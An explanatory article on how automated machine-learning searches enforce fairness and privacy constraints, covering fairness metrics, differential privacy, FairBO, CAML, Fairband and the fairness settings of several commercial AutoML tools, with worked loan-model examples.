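# Fairness and Privacy Constraints in Automated Machine Learning

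## How automated search builds a model, and where constraints enter

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that searches for a machine-learning pipeline instead of having a person design it. A pipeline covers every step from raw records to a decision: cleaning the data, choosing the features (input columns such as income or years in a job), fitting a model, and setting the score above which the answer is yes. In the basic arrangement, the user supplies a dataset and a metric to optimise, and the system returns a pipeline tuned to that metric (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, *Can Fairness be Automated?*, 2023). Auto-WEKA, from 2012, was an early AutoML system. *FairAgent* (2025) lists it with Auto-sklearn and H2O AutoML as notable examples, all meant to reduce the expertise that machine learning requires.

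The metric is usually some form of accuracy, but accuracy is rarely all that matters when a pipeline makes decisions about people. In *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020) give the example of a credit model, tuned only for accuracy, that unfairly predicts high risk for some groups of applicants. A model can also leak information about the customers whose records trained it. Law and ethics limit both unfair predictions and leaks. A person designing a model by hand can keep those limits in mind, but in a conventional automated search, they reliably affect the outcome only if someone writes them into the search. They can be written in at several places, and the choice of place can lead to different models.

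### The search loop

A candidate is one pipeline that the search trains and scores. The software picks a candidate, fits it to the training data, and scores it on validation data, which are records not used in the fitting. It stores the score with the candidate's settings and repeats the process with another candidate until the time budget runs out, then returns the candidate with the best score. More sophisticated methods use the scores so far to choose the next candidate.

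The simplest version is hyperparameter optimisation. A hyperparameter is a setting that someone, or some program, fixes before training, such as the depth of a decision tree or the learning rate of a neural network. Training then finds the model's internal weights. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, write the problem in a form equivalent to this:

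minimise f(λ) = Err(h, V) over λ ∈ Λ, where h = A(D, λ)

Here λ is a full set of hyperparameters and Λ is the search space, the set of all λ the search may try. A is the learning algorithm, D the training data, h the resulting model, V the validation data and Err a measure of error. The formula has one optimisation problem inside another, because computing f for a single λ means running A from start to finish. For ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, one such run on a small benchmark takes more than two hours on the cloud machine in Franceschi and colleagues' example.

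Hyperparameters are chosen on separate validation data because many of them exist to limit a model's complexity, and more complex models nearly always fit the training data better. In the case that Franceschi and colleagues work through, fitting the weights and hyperparameters together on the training data would push the penalty on large weights to the smallest value available, whatever the data looked like. Using validation data creates a smaller problem, since part of the winning candidate's score comes from luck with those particular records. An unbiased estimate of its performance therefore needs a third set, the test data, which the search never uses.

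The contents of the search space can decide the result. The same monograph reports a 2015 experiment by Yogatama and colleagues on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. The researchers tuned seven hyperparameters of logistic regression, a plain linear method. Four of these hyperparameters controlled how the text was turned into features. The tuned model reached 91.56% accuracy, compared with 91.58% and 92.22% for two convolutional neural networks, the leading approach at the time.

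Nothing in the formula restricts λ to numbers. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, treated the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter, at the root of a tree whose branches hold the settings of each algorithm. They named this the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem:

best (j, λ) = argmin over j and λ ∈ Λⱼ of (1/k) · Σᵢ L(Aⱼ, λ, Tᵢ, Vᵢ), for i = 1 to k

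Aⱼ is the j-th algorithm and Λⱼ is its space of settings. L is the loss (for Thornton and colleagues, the misclassification rate) when that algorithm trains on Tᵢ and predicts on Vᵢ. The sum averages the loss over k splits of the same data into training and validation parts, which reduces the effect of any one lucky split. Auto-WEKA's space contained 39 classifiers, 3 methods of searching for features and 8 of evaluating them, so a single search chose the features, the algorithm and its settings.

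Feature selection can also be the entire search. The candidates are then subsets of the available columns, and 30 columns already give more than a billion subsets. Neural architecture search applies the loop to the structure of a neural network, meaning the operations it contains and how they connect. One benchmark that Franceschi and colleagues describe allows only a small repeated block with at most seven nodes, nine connections and three possible operations per node, yet it contains about 400,000 architectures.

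Few searches can try every candidate, so methods differ in how they use a limited number of training runs. Random search draws each candidate from a fixed distribution, regardless of earlier scores. If one candidate in eight is good enough, 23 draws give a 95% chance of finding one. Bayesian optimisation fits a quick-to-evaluate statistical model to the scores so far and uses its predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next candidate. Successive halving starts many candidates with a little training (a few passes through the data, say), keeps the best fraction and trains those further, which works well only if early rankings resemble final ones.

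### Fairness metrics and differential privacy

Suppose a lender's model outputs Ŷ = 1 for applicants it would approve. Y = 1 marks applicants who would in fact repay, and S records which of two groups an applicant belongs to. The common fairness metrics all compare a rate across the groups. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable predictions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

Repayment does not appear in this formula, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to it for that reason. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, so long as the percentages matched. And if the two groups repay at different rates, even a perfect predictor violates it. Their alternatives take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires equal true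 positive rates, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = 1)

Equalised odds demands this and also equal false positive rates, which covers the people who would default:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1), for both y = 0 and y = 1

A perfect predictor passes both tests, but both rely on the recorded outcomes being correct. Weerts and colleagues mention models of reoffending that learn from arrest records, which cover only some crimes and may reflect biased policing. Equalised odds, measured against such records, leaves their bias in place, while demographic parity works against the status quo but can be a clumsy way to do so. Which metric suits a case depends on why the groups differ, which cannot be determined from the data alone. Perrone and colleagues, who built one of the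 automated methods, concluded that in practice nobody can delegate the choice of metric to an automatic agent.

Exact equality is rare in real data, so software measures the disparity, which is the absolute difference between the two sides of the equation. Equalised odds has two disparities, one for each value of y. Neutatz, Biessmann and Abedjan (2021), in *Enforcing Constraints for Machine Learning Systems via Declarative Feature Selection*, instead score equal opportunity as one minus the disparity, so their requirement of "more than 90%" means a disparity below 0.10.

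Differential privacy applies to the training procedure, whatever predictions come out of it. Let R be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a training algorithm that adds noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in that one of them contains one extra record. In the form that *Automatic Clipping* (2022) gives, R is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

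P(R(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(R(D′) ∈ E) + δ

If each person contributes one record, the inequality bounds how much anyone's presence in the data can change the output. ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. δ is a small allowance for cases in which the ε bound fails. Ignoring δ, ε = 0.1 lets one record raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.72, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, which is a very weak guarantee on its own.

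Developers usually obtain the guarantee for neural networks with differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) calls the standard technique. Each training step draws a random batch of records and computes each record's gradient, which is the change in the weights that would best reduce the error on that record. The algorithm clips every gradient to a maximum length, averages the clipped gradients, and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that maximum. Clipping limits how much any single record can change the model, and the noise masks the remaining influence. The developer chooses the privacy budget, which determines the amount of noise. More noise generally makes the model less accurate.

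### Four ways for a constraint to enter

Five loan models with invented figures illustrate the choices. Error is the share of wrong decisions on validation data, and disparity is the gap in approval rates between two groups.

| Model | Error | Demographic-parity disparity |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.150 | 0.18 |
| M2 | 0.158 | 0.11 |
| M3 | 0.165 | 0.048 |
| M4 | 0.172 | 0.03 |
| M5 (rejects everyone) | 0.24 | 0 |

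A search for accuracy alone picks M1, which approves one group at a rate 18 percentage points higher than the other. M5 approves no one, so it has no disparity, and its error of 0.24 is the share of applicants who would have repaid. No model in the table beats another on both error and disparity, so all five, including M5, lie on the Pareto front, the set of candidates that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another.

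Real searches turn up choices like these. Perrone and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, varying only ordinary hyperparameters at random, and plotted accuracy against unfairness. Among the random forests (a method that combines many decision trees), accepting a drop in accuracy from 0.69 to 0.67 cut unfairness from 0.13 to 0.04. If candidates of similar accuracy differ this much in fairness, how a constraint enters the search has a good deal of influence over which model is chosen.

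One option is a fixed limit, a rule set before the search that every candidate automatically satisfies. For example, designers can ban a feature by removing its column from the dataset, or rule out a processing step by removing it from the search space. In *AutoML in Heavily Constrained Applications*, Neutatz, Lindauer and Abedjan (2023) cite a finding by Schelter and colleagues that filling gaps in the data with the column's average introduces bias, and they advise leaving that step out of the search space when fairness matters. Designers also set fixed limits unintentionally. Weerts and colleagues point out that a search space restricted to easily interpretable models may contain none complex enough to fit every group well.

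A threshold constraint instead sets a limit on a measured quantity, and the search checks each candidate against it after training. If τ is the largest disparity allowed, the search minimises error among the candidates with disparity ≤ τ. At τ = 0.05, it rejects M1 and M2 and picks M3, the most accurate of the rest. The constraint can use any numerical metric. Constrained Bayesian optimisation also uses the predicted chance of meeting the constraint to decide which candidate to train next. Mainstream AutoML systems were slow to offer these features. Neutatz, Lindauer and Abedjan found in 2023 that the leading systems did not support constraints on the final pipeline without modification.

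A weighted objective combines accuracy and fairness into a single score, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. If w is the weight on accuracy, the search minimises w × error + (1 − w) × disparity. At w = 0.5 it selects M4, which scores 0.101 against 0.1065 for M3. The objective penalises disparity but sets no separate ceiling for it, so at w = 0.95 the search selects M1, which has a disparity of 0.18. *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (2026) uses this approach, combining several performance and fairness criteria in one evaluation function.

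Finally, the search can be allowed to change choices that affect fairness or privacy, such as whether to rebalance the training data between groups, where to put the approval cut-off, and the value of ε. Making these choices searchable settings does not protect anyone by itself, because a search that scores candidates only on accuracy will use them to improve accuracy. If it can set ε, it will tend towards weak privacy, since noise reduces accuracy. The search also needs a threshold constraint or a weighted objective so that it favours fairer or more private candidates.

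### Checks before training and checks after it

Some constraints need no trained model to check. Neutatz, Biessmann and Abedjan use this as a main dividing line in their classification. If a user allows at most five features, the software can discard every larger subset at once, without training anything. A privacy budget belongs on the same side of the line, because a private training algorithm takes ε as an input and whatever model it produces carries the guarantee. (That covers one training run; a search that trains many candidates on the same records generally spends more in total.)

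Equal opportunity can be checked only after training, because it depends on the model's predictions. The software has to train the candidate, run it on validation data, and compare the predictions with true outcomes separately for each group. Demographic parity also requires a trained model, but the check needs only predictions and group membership, not outcomes. Every candidate that fails either check has therefore already used up a training run. A search cannot avoid this waste by staying well below the limit, since the best permitted candidates often lie right at its edge, as Franceschi and colleagues note. M3, for example, has a disparity of 0.048 against a limit of 0.05. The measured disparity is also only an estimate, and a poor one when a group has few members in the data.

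A constraint that is normally measured on a finished pipeline can sometimes be checked before the pipeline is built. Prediction time, for example, depends directly on the number of features if the rest of the pipeline stays the same. Neutatz, Biessmann and Abedjan suggest learning that relationship once and then screening feature subsets by size alone.

A ban on a feature is easy to verify, but it restricts only the model's inputs, and the people it is supposed to protect care about the decisions. Hardt and colleagues call banning the protected attribute "fairness through unawareness" and reject it as ineffective, because other features usually carry much of the same information. In the United States, for example, a ZIP code can stand in for race. A lender that deletes the race column and keeps the address has complied with its own fixed limit, but it must still train the model and compare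 approval rates to find out whether the decisions changed.

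## Fairness as a threshold each model must meet

A lender that has to compare approval rates after every training run can have the search make the comparison automatically. Even random search can enforce a threshold by training candidates as usual, then dropping those with a disparity above τ and returning the most accurate of the rest. But if most of the search space is over the limit, most of the training runs are wasted. Perrone and colleagues designed Fair Bayesian Optimization (FairBO) to waste fewer runs.

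### How FairBO picks the next candidate

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation uses one statistical model, which predicts the error of untried candidates. FairBO fits a second model that predicts their disparity. Both are Gaussian processes, which give a bell curve for each untried candidate, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The curve is narrow near settings the search has already tried and wide far from them.

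Let f* be the lowest error among the candidates that have met the limit so far. An untried candidate λ with error f(λ) would improve on this by f* − f(λ), or by nothing if its error is higher. The expected improvement averages that gain over the bell curve for error:

EI(λ) = E[max(0, f* − f(λ))] = σ · (z · Φ(z) + φ(z)), where z = (f* − μ) / σ

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. The value is high if the predicted error is low, or if the prediction is so uncertain that the error could turn out low. The disparity model then gives the probability that the candidate's disparity c(λ) is within the limit, and FairBO multiplies the two:

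score(λ) = EI(λ) · P(c(λ) ≤ τ)

It trains the candidate with the highest score, measures its error and disparity, refits both models with the new result, and repeats until the budget runs out. Two invented candidates show the effect of the second factor when τ = 0.05 and f* = 0.165. The ± figures are standard deviations.

| Untried candidate | Predicted error | Predicted disparity | Expected improvement | Chance of meeting τ | Score |
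|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.150 ± 0.010 | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.0153 | 4% | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.160 ± 0.010 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.0070 | 69% | 0.0048 |

A search for accuracy alone would train A. FairBO trains B because B is far more likely to meet the fairness threshold, even though its expected improvement in accuracy is less than half of A's.

The formula has no value for f* until some candidate has met the limit. FairBO starts with a few random candidates, and if none of them qualifies, it ignores error and trains whichever candidate is most likely to meet τ. It switches to the full score once it finds an acceptable candidate, even an inaccurate one. Perrone and colleagues consider this phase most useful when only a small part of the search space qualifies, because a search that kept minimizing error could spend its whole budget outside that part.

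With the five loan models from the previous section and τ = 0.05 again, the random start might produce M1 and M2, which are both over the limit. The search then favors low disparity regardless of error and may well train M5, which rejects everyone. M5 is a poor model, but as the first acceptable candidate it provides a usable benchmark, setting f* at 0.24. M4 then lowers f* to 0.172, and M3 to 0.165. The search returns M3, although M1 and M2 both make fewer errors.

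A user may want limits on several metrics at once. FairBO can merge them into one yes-or-no result (all limits met, or not) and fit a model that predicts the chance of a yes. This discards the information about which limit a candidate missed and by how much. The alternative is to fit a separate disparity model for each of the D metrics and multiply their probabilities:

P(λ) = P(c₁(λ) ≤ τ₁) · P(c₂(λ) ≤ τ₂) · … · P(c_D(λ) ≤ τ_D)

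Multiplying the probabilities of meeting each limit is correct only if the metrics are independent, which is doubtful when they all come from the same predictions. If each of three limits has a 70% chance of being met, the product is 34%, but if the three disparities rise and fall together, the chance of meeting all three is close to 70%. This error can steer the search towards worse candidates, but those that exceed a limit are still rejected because acceptance depends on the measured disparities.

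FairBO does not change the learning algorithm, so it works with any algorithm and any metric that yields a number. It needs to know people's groups to measure disparity, but the finished model can make predictions without that information. The user must set τ in advance, and someone who cannot may prefer to see the whole range of trade-offs before choosing.

### Experiments on income, credit and reoffending

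Perrone and colleagues used three standard datasets. Adult contains United States census records and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit is used to classify people as good or bad credit risks, and COMPAS to predict reoffending. The protected attribute was gender in Adult and German Credit, and ethnicity in COMPAS, grouped as white or non-white. They tuned four kinds of model: random forests, neural networks, a linear model, and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting earlier errors. They split the records at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation, gave every search method the same five random starting candidates, and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

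The main comparison used random forests tuned with a limit of 0.05 on the demographic-parity disparity. On Adult, FairBO reached its best acceptable model five times faster than random search. In the one Adult run that Perrone and colleagues plotted in full, ordinary Bayesian optimisation kept refining accurate models that were over the limit and finished with no acceptable model, because its score does not include disparity. Random search did find acceptable models in that run, but the best was equivalent to M5, with an accuracy of about 0.763, which anyone can get on Adult by predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000.

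FairBO's advantage is speed, since Perrone and colleagues expect all the methods to end up with similar models if the budget is large enough. They report that FairBO also compared well when they tuned XGBoost and neural networks, loosened the limit to 0.15, or replaced demographic parity with equal opportunity.

They also added limits one at a time, again with random forests on Adult and 100 training runs per search. They first limited the gap in false positive rates, then added limits on equal opportunity and then demographic parity, all at 0.05. The chosen model became fairer with each addition and lost relatively little accuracy. This is encouraging for users who cannot settle on a single metric, though the experiment covered only one algorithm and one dataset.

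Most methods before FairBO enforced fairness limits by building fairness into the training or the data. The next comparison gave each method 100 tuning runs on a linear model with a looser demographic-parity limit of 0.1. Fair empirical risk minimisation (FERM) and the method of Zafar and colleagues add a fairness constraint to training. Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second model that predicts people's group from the first model's outputs. The other two specialised methods change only the data. FERM preprocessing transforms the features before training, and SMOTE, as used here, removes the protected attribute and rebalances the records.

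| Method | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERM | 0.164 ± 0.010 | 0.185 ± 0.012 | 0.285 ± 0.009 |
| Zafar | 0.187 ± 0.001 | 0.272 ± 0.004 | 0.411 ± 0.063 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.237 ± 0.001 | 0.227 ± 0.008 | 0.327 ± 0.002 |
| FERM preprocessing | 0.228 ± 0.013 | 0.231 ± 0.015 | 0.343 ± 0.002 |
| SMOTE | 0.178 ± 0.005 | 0.206 ± 0.004 | 0.321 ± 0.002 |
| FairBO | 0.175 ± 0.007 | 0.196 ± 0.005 | 0.307 ± 0.001 |

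The figures are the validation errors of the best models that met the fairness limit. FERM had the lowest error on all three datasets, 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points below FairBO. It can adjust the model's weights directly, while FairBO can only change the hyperparameters. FairBO came second on all three datasets, although its lead over SMOTE on Adult is well within the margin of error. Adversarial debiasing had an error of 0.237 on Adult, no better than predicting a low income for everybody. The comparison slightly disadvantages the three methods that act during training, because they tended to produce models fairer than the limit required, which probably made them less accurate.

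A user can combine the two approaches, because specialised methods have hyperparameters too. Perrone and colleagues used FairBO to tune Zafar's method and adversarial debiasing. Tuning produced more accurate models that still met the fairness threshold, and FairBO tended to find them in fewer runs than random search or ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

All these errors and disparities come from validation data, the same 30% of records that the searches used to select their models. They show how quickly a method finds a model that stays within the disparity limit on those records. A model that only just stays within the limit there may exceed it on new people.

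### Why regularisation settings affect disparity most

Ordinary hyperparameters can affect fairness. Perrone and colleagues trained 1,000 random candidates for each pairing of algorithm and dataset and estimated how much each setting contributed to the variation in demographic-parity disparity. The most influential settings were generally those that control regularisation, meaning how strongly training favours simpler models. These were the maximum tree depth for random forests, the penalty on large weights for the linear model, and either a similar penalty or the number of trees for XGBoost. For neural networks, the most influential setting was the initial learning rate, which also acts as a regulariser when the length of training is fixed. When the researchers froze the most influential setting at its default value on Adult, fewer candidates met the fairness limit. Designers who reduce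 the search space to save time should therefore be cautious about removing these settings.

Perrone and colleagues offer an explanation as a conjecture. Consider a linear model that adds up weighted features and answers yes if the total w · x is at least zero. Suppose that group membership S is one of the features, with weight w_S, and is unrelated to the others. Moving a person from one group to the other changes the total by w_S, so the answer changes only for people whose total lies within w_S of the cut-off:

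disparity ≤ P(−w_S ≤ w · x < 0 | S = 0)

Regularisation shrinks w_S, which leaves fewer people in that band. It also shrinks the weights of proxies for group membership, such as an address. It is the setting that lowers disparity most reliably, but with an extremely strong penalty all the weights approach zero and the model gives everyone the same answer. That model satisfies every metric defined in the previous section without having learned anything from the data. FairBO avoids this by searching for lower error within the fairness limit.

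### CAML: learning the search space from earlier runs

For each new dataset, FairBO learns from scratch which settings meet the limit, and it searches whatever space the user provides. This is manageable with a handful of hyperparameters, but a full AutoML system may have hundreds, and a search of a few minutes can cover only a tiny part of such a space. CAML, which Neutatz and colleagues describe in *AutoML in Heavily Constrained Applications*, uses what it has learned from other datasets to shrink the space before the search begins.

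The preparation takes weeks, but it happens only once. CAML repeatedly draws a dataset, a set of limits and a configuration. The configuration determines which of 302 hyperparameters the search may change (the rest keep their default values) and how it validates candidates. CAML runs the search ten times with that configuration and records how often it beats the default configuration, which lets the search change every hyperparameter. A random forest then learns to predict this win rate from a description of the dataset, the limits and the configuration. About half of the later draws are random. The others are the combinations for which the forest's predictions are least certain, since these improve it most.

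Two weeks of this produced 6,915 examples. In another two weeks, CAML used the forest to collect 11,911 promising configurations for random datasets and limits. When a user provides a new dataset and limits, another forest ranks all the configurations in under a second, and the search starts with the top one. For a five-minute search with no other limits, CAML left an average of only 55 of the 302 hyperparameters open.

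Within the reduced space, CAML handles limits with a single score, which it maximises:

score = −(Δ₁ + … + Δₙ) + [all limits met] · BA

Δᵢ is the amount by which a candidate misses limit i, or zero if the candidate meets it. The bracket equals 1 if the candidate meets every limit and 0 otherwise. BA is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on people who would repay and the accuracy on people who would default. At τ = 0.05, M1 scores −0.13 and M2 scores −0.06, so moving from M1 to M2 counts as progress even though both fail. Any model that meets the limit scores above both. M5 is right about every defaulter and wrong about everyone else, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, which shows its weakness more clearly than its ordinary accuracy of 0.76.

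CAML can also combine models into an ensemble. It adds a model only if the ensemble still meets every limit, because models that each meet the limits may not meet them when combined.

Neutatz and colleagues tested equal-opportunity limits on five datasets, with five minutes per search and ten repetitions. To set realistic but demanding limits, they ran random tasks for a day and chose values among the strictest that the resulting pipelines had achieved. In the table, "CAML, full space" is CAML without the learned configurations. Spearmint is an older system that, like FairBO, uses constrained Bayesian optimisation with Gaussian processes. Auto-Sklearn2 didn't support fairness limits, so the researchers added them using CAML's approach.

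| Largest disparity allowed | 0 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Sklearn2, extended | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Spearmint | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| CAML, full space | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| CAML, learned space | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The entries are average balanced accuracies. Guessing gives 0.5, so averages far below that must include searches that found nothing and counted as zero. CAML with the learned space did best at every limit except zero. Most of its advantage comes from the rest of the system, though, because the full-space version came within two points of it at the three looser limits. Learning the space made a large difference only at 0.001, where results varied a good deal between repetitions. It helped much more with limits on training time, raising balanced accuracy from 0.46 to 0.61 at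 the strictest setting.

Neutatz and colleagues give two reasons for the weak effect on fairness. Disparity depends heavily on the data, and CAML's description of a dataset includes nothing about the protected attribute. CAML also had only 17 fairness datasets to learn from, compared with 207 general ones. It still learned some things specific to fairness. Under equal-opportunity limits, it was much less likely to include nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the majority answer among similar past cases and may amplify bias in those cases. It filled missing values with the median and avoided the mean, in line with Schelter and colleagues' finding on mean imputation.

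Limits can also interact. When the researchers combined limits in pairs, such as equal opportunity with training time, in 65% of cases CAML chose a configuration that it had never chosen for either limit alone. An engineer who tuned the search space by hand for each limit separately would have missed these configurations.

### When no candidate qualifies

In the CAML results, Auto-Sklearn2 scored highest at zero disparity, with 0.50, because it falls back on a dummy classifier if it finds nothing else. A dummy classifier gives everyone the same answer, so its true positive rates are identical in both groups and it meets any equal-opportunity limit, however strict. Neutatz and colleagues left dummy classifiers out of CAML, arguing that users expect an AutoML system to fit actual models. CAML's average of 0.10 is what five datasets would give if four in five searches returned nothing and the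 rest did no better than guessing. The researchers note that some of their test datasets could not satisfy the strictest limits.

Whether a fairness limit is achievable therefore depends partly on whether the search space contains constant models. If it does, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds are always achievable, and the search can report success while returning a useless model. At τ = 0.02, M5 is the only one of the five loan models that passes. If the designer excludes M5, no model passes, and the lender learns that none of the useful models found so far meets the limit.

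The second outcome is better for the user if the software reports it clearly. An empty result does not prove that the limit cannot be met, since a longer search or a wider space might succeed. The software is most useful if it reports that no candidate qualified and shows the closest one with its measured disparity, marked as a failure. CAML's score already provides the ranking. With M5 excluded and τ = 0.02, M4 comes closest at −0.01. The lender can then extend the search, collect better data, reconsider the limit or decide not to automate the decision. If the software returned M4 without reporting the failure, the lender would not get to make that choice. If constant models remain in the search space, a second threshold for minimum balanced accuracy keeps them from being selected.

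### Fairness thresholds in current AutoML tools

Perrone and colleagues released their code through AutoGluon, an open-source AutoML system, but in 2023 Neutatz and colleagues listed it among the leading systems without built-in support for such limits. Several tools now accept a fairness threshold or apply their own, but they use it in quite different ways.

MLJAR's *API documentation* describes the most direct version of this approach. The user passes the protected attributes to the open-source package and can set a fairness metric and a threshold. The default metric is the demographic parity ratio, which is the lowest group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the highest group's. By default, this ratio must exceed 0.8, the figure used in the four-fifths rule of United States employment law. For the demographic parity difference, which corresponds to disparity as defined here, the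 default limit is 0.1.

*Fairness in Automated Machine Learning* (Płońska and Płoński, 2023), by the package's developers, shows what happens when a model misses the threshold. On Adult, the first XGBoost model had a log loss (a measure of error in predicted probabilities) of 0.303, but its fairness ratio was below 0.8. The software reweighted the training records to balance the groups and trained again, which raised the log loss to 0.314. It then adjusted the weights further, and the third model reached a ratio of 0.8275 with a log loss of 0.325. The software returned the third model even though it had the highest log loss, so the threshold determined the choice. This search reweights the data after a model misses the threshold and, unlike FairBO, does not predict which settings are likely to meet it.

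Whether a model passes can depend on whether fairness is measured as a ratio or a difference. Esri's *Mitigating salary bias due to gender using Automl fairness*, a tutorial for the company's ArcGIS mapping software, trains a model on similar census data. The model predicts a high salary for 8.0% of women and 28.1% of men. The ratio is 0.29, far below the required 0.8, but the difference of 0.20 is within Esri's limit of 0.25. The same difference would fail MLJAR's limit of 0.1. Esri's Python interface lets users set their own threshold, and one step of the tutorial is titled "Reducing the threshold for a successful mitigation", which is another way to deal with a limit that the search cannot meet. In the desktop version, according to Esri's *Train Using AutoML (GeoAI Tools)*, users choose the protected attributes and the metric, but no listed parameter sets the limit.

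In IBM's AutoAI, a ratio below the threshold triggers a warning. IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* describes a setting that checks each pipeline's ratio and by default reports bias below 0.80. The check alone does not affect the search. To include fairness in the search, the user has to change the optimisation metric to "Accuracy and disparate impact". This combined score equals the pipeline's accuracy if the ratio is between 0.9 and 1.11 and is lower otherwise. A pipeline with a ratio of 0.85 would therefore pass the default check but still receive a reduced score in the search.

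Oracle's *Fairness*, part of the documentation for its AutoMLx package, describes a component that adjusts a finished model. It multiplies the model's predicted probabilities by a different number for each group and searches for the numbers that give the best trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. If users set an absolute limit on disparity, the component picks the most accurate version within that limit. By default, it instead picks the fairest version whose accuracy is at most 5% (in relative terms) below the best it found. Applied to the five loan models, this default rule would require an accuracy of at least 0.8075 and select M4, with a disparity of 0.03. If M3 and M4 did not exist, it would select M2, with a disparity of 0.11, and give no warning.

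The default rule can always return a model because the most accurate version always falls within its 5% accuracy tolerance. With an absolute fairness limit, there may be no version that qualifies. In Oracle's *Source code for guardian_ai.fairness.bias_mitigation.sklearn*, the open-source version of the component, the selection function removes every version over the limit and then looks up the best of those left. It doesn't handle an empty list separately, so if no version met the limit, the result would most likely be a programming error. The error would prevent the function from returning an unfair model, but it wouldn't show the user how close the search came to meeting the limit.

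## Fairness as a score traded against accuracy

A search with a weighted objective always returns a candidate, because no level of disparity disqualifies one, whereas a search with a fairness threshold may return nothing. The weight determines how much disparity can be traded for accuracy.

### What each weight accepts

As in the first section, the search minimises w × error + (1 − w) × disparity, where w is the weight on accuracy. Four values of w pick four different models from the five loan models:

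| w | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | Model picked | Its disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1530 | 0.1532 | 0.1533 | 0.1578 | 0.2160 | M1 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.1560 | 0.1484 | 0.1416 | 0.1436 | 0.1920 | M3 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.1650 | 0.1340 | 0.1065 | 0.1010 | 0.1200 | M4 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.1740 | 0.1196 | 0.0714 | 0.0584 | 0.0480 | M5 | 0 |

A lender that sets w = 0.9 gets a gap of 18 percentage points in approval rates. At w = 0.8 the gap is 4.8 points, and at w = 0.2 the search picks the model that has no gap because it rejects everyone.

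The search allows up to (1 − w)/w points of extra error for each point of disparity it removes. This limit is 0.11 at w = 0.9, 0.25 at w = 0.8, 1 at w = 0.5 and 4 at w = 0.2. Replacing M1 with M3 removes 13.2 points of disparity and adds 1.5 points of error, or 0.114 points of error for each point of disparity, which is slightly above the limit at w = 0.9 and well below it at w = 0.8.

The lender cannot know these exchange rates before the search, because they depend on the data and the candidates. Here, lowering w from 0.90 to 0.89 switches the choice from M1 to M3, which cuts the disparity by almost three-quarters. On another dataset the same change might have no effect, whereas a threshold of 0.05 sets the same limit on the measured gap for every dataset.

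Some organisations know how much they would pay for fairness. *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of one that will spend a fixed sum for each false positive it avoids in the disadvantaged group. If nobody can name such a figure, the paper recommends displaying all the Pareto-optimal models and letting stakeholders choose. Setting the trade-off gets harder as metrics are added. *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* combines three fairness metrics and two performance metrics in a single score.

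### Fairband and its self-adjusting weight

*A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by the same team, shows why even a crude weight can help. The team plotted thousands of models trained on the Adult census data. One of them, which a search for accuracy alone would have passed over, was 44.8% fairer than the most accurate model and only 0.8% less accurate.

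Their algorithm, Fairband, builds on Hyperband, which runs successive halving several times with different numbers of starting candidates. In the version that Cruz and colleagues used, the first run starts 81 candidates on 1.2% of the training data and keeps the best third at each step, while the last run trains just five candidates, all on the full data from the outset. Fairband changes only the ranking that decides which candidates continue. It ranks them by

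g(λ) = w · ρ(λ) + (1 − w) · φ(λ)

Here ρ is a performance metric and φ is a fairness metric. Both range from 0 to 1, and higher values are better, so this search maximises its score. The fairness metric adds almost no computation because it uses the same predictions as the performance metric.

The default is w = 0.5, which treats one unit of fairness as worth exactly one unit of performance. To avoid that assumption, Cruz and colleagues designed a variant, FB-auto, that recalculates the weight in every round:

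w = 0.5 · (φ̄ − ρ̄) + 0.5

φ̄ and ρ̄ are the average fairness and average performance of the candidates in that round. The difference between them can run from −1 to 1, and the formula maps that range onto weights from 0 to 1. Suppose that in an early round the candidates average 0.60 on fairness and 0.20 on performance. Then w = 0.70, and the ranking favours performance. If a later round averages 0.30 on fairness and 0.60 on performance, w falls to 0.35 and the ranking favours fairness. Candidates trained on little data tend to perform poorly, so the search typically starts by emphasising performance and moves towards fairness as training proceeds. For the final choice, FB-auto computes the weight from the averages over every candidate it has tried. The researchers do not recommend a moving weight for Bayesian optimisation, which needs a stable target to model.

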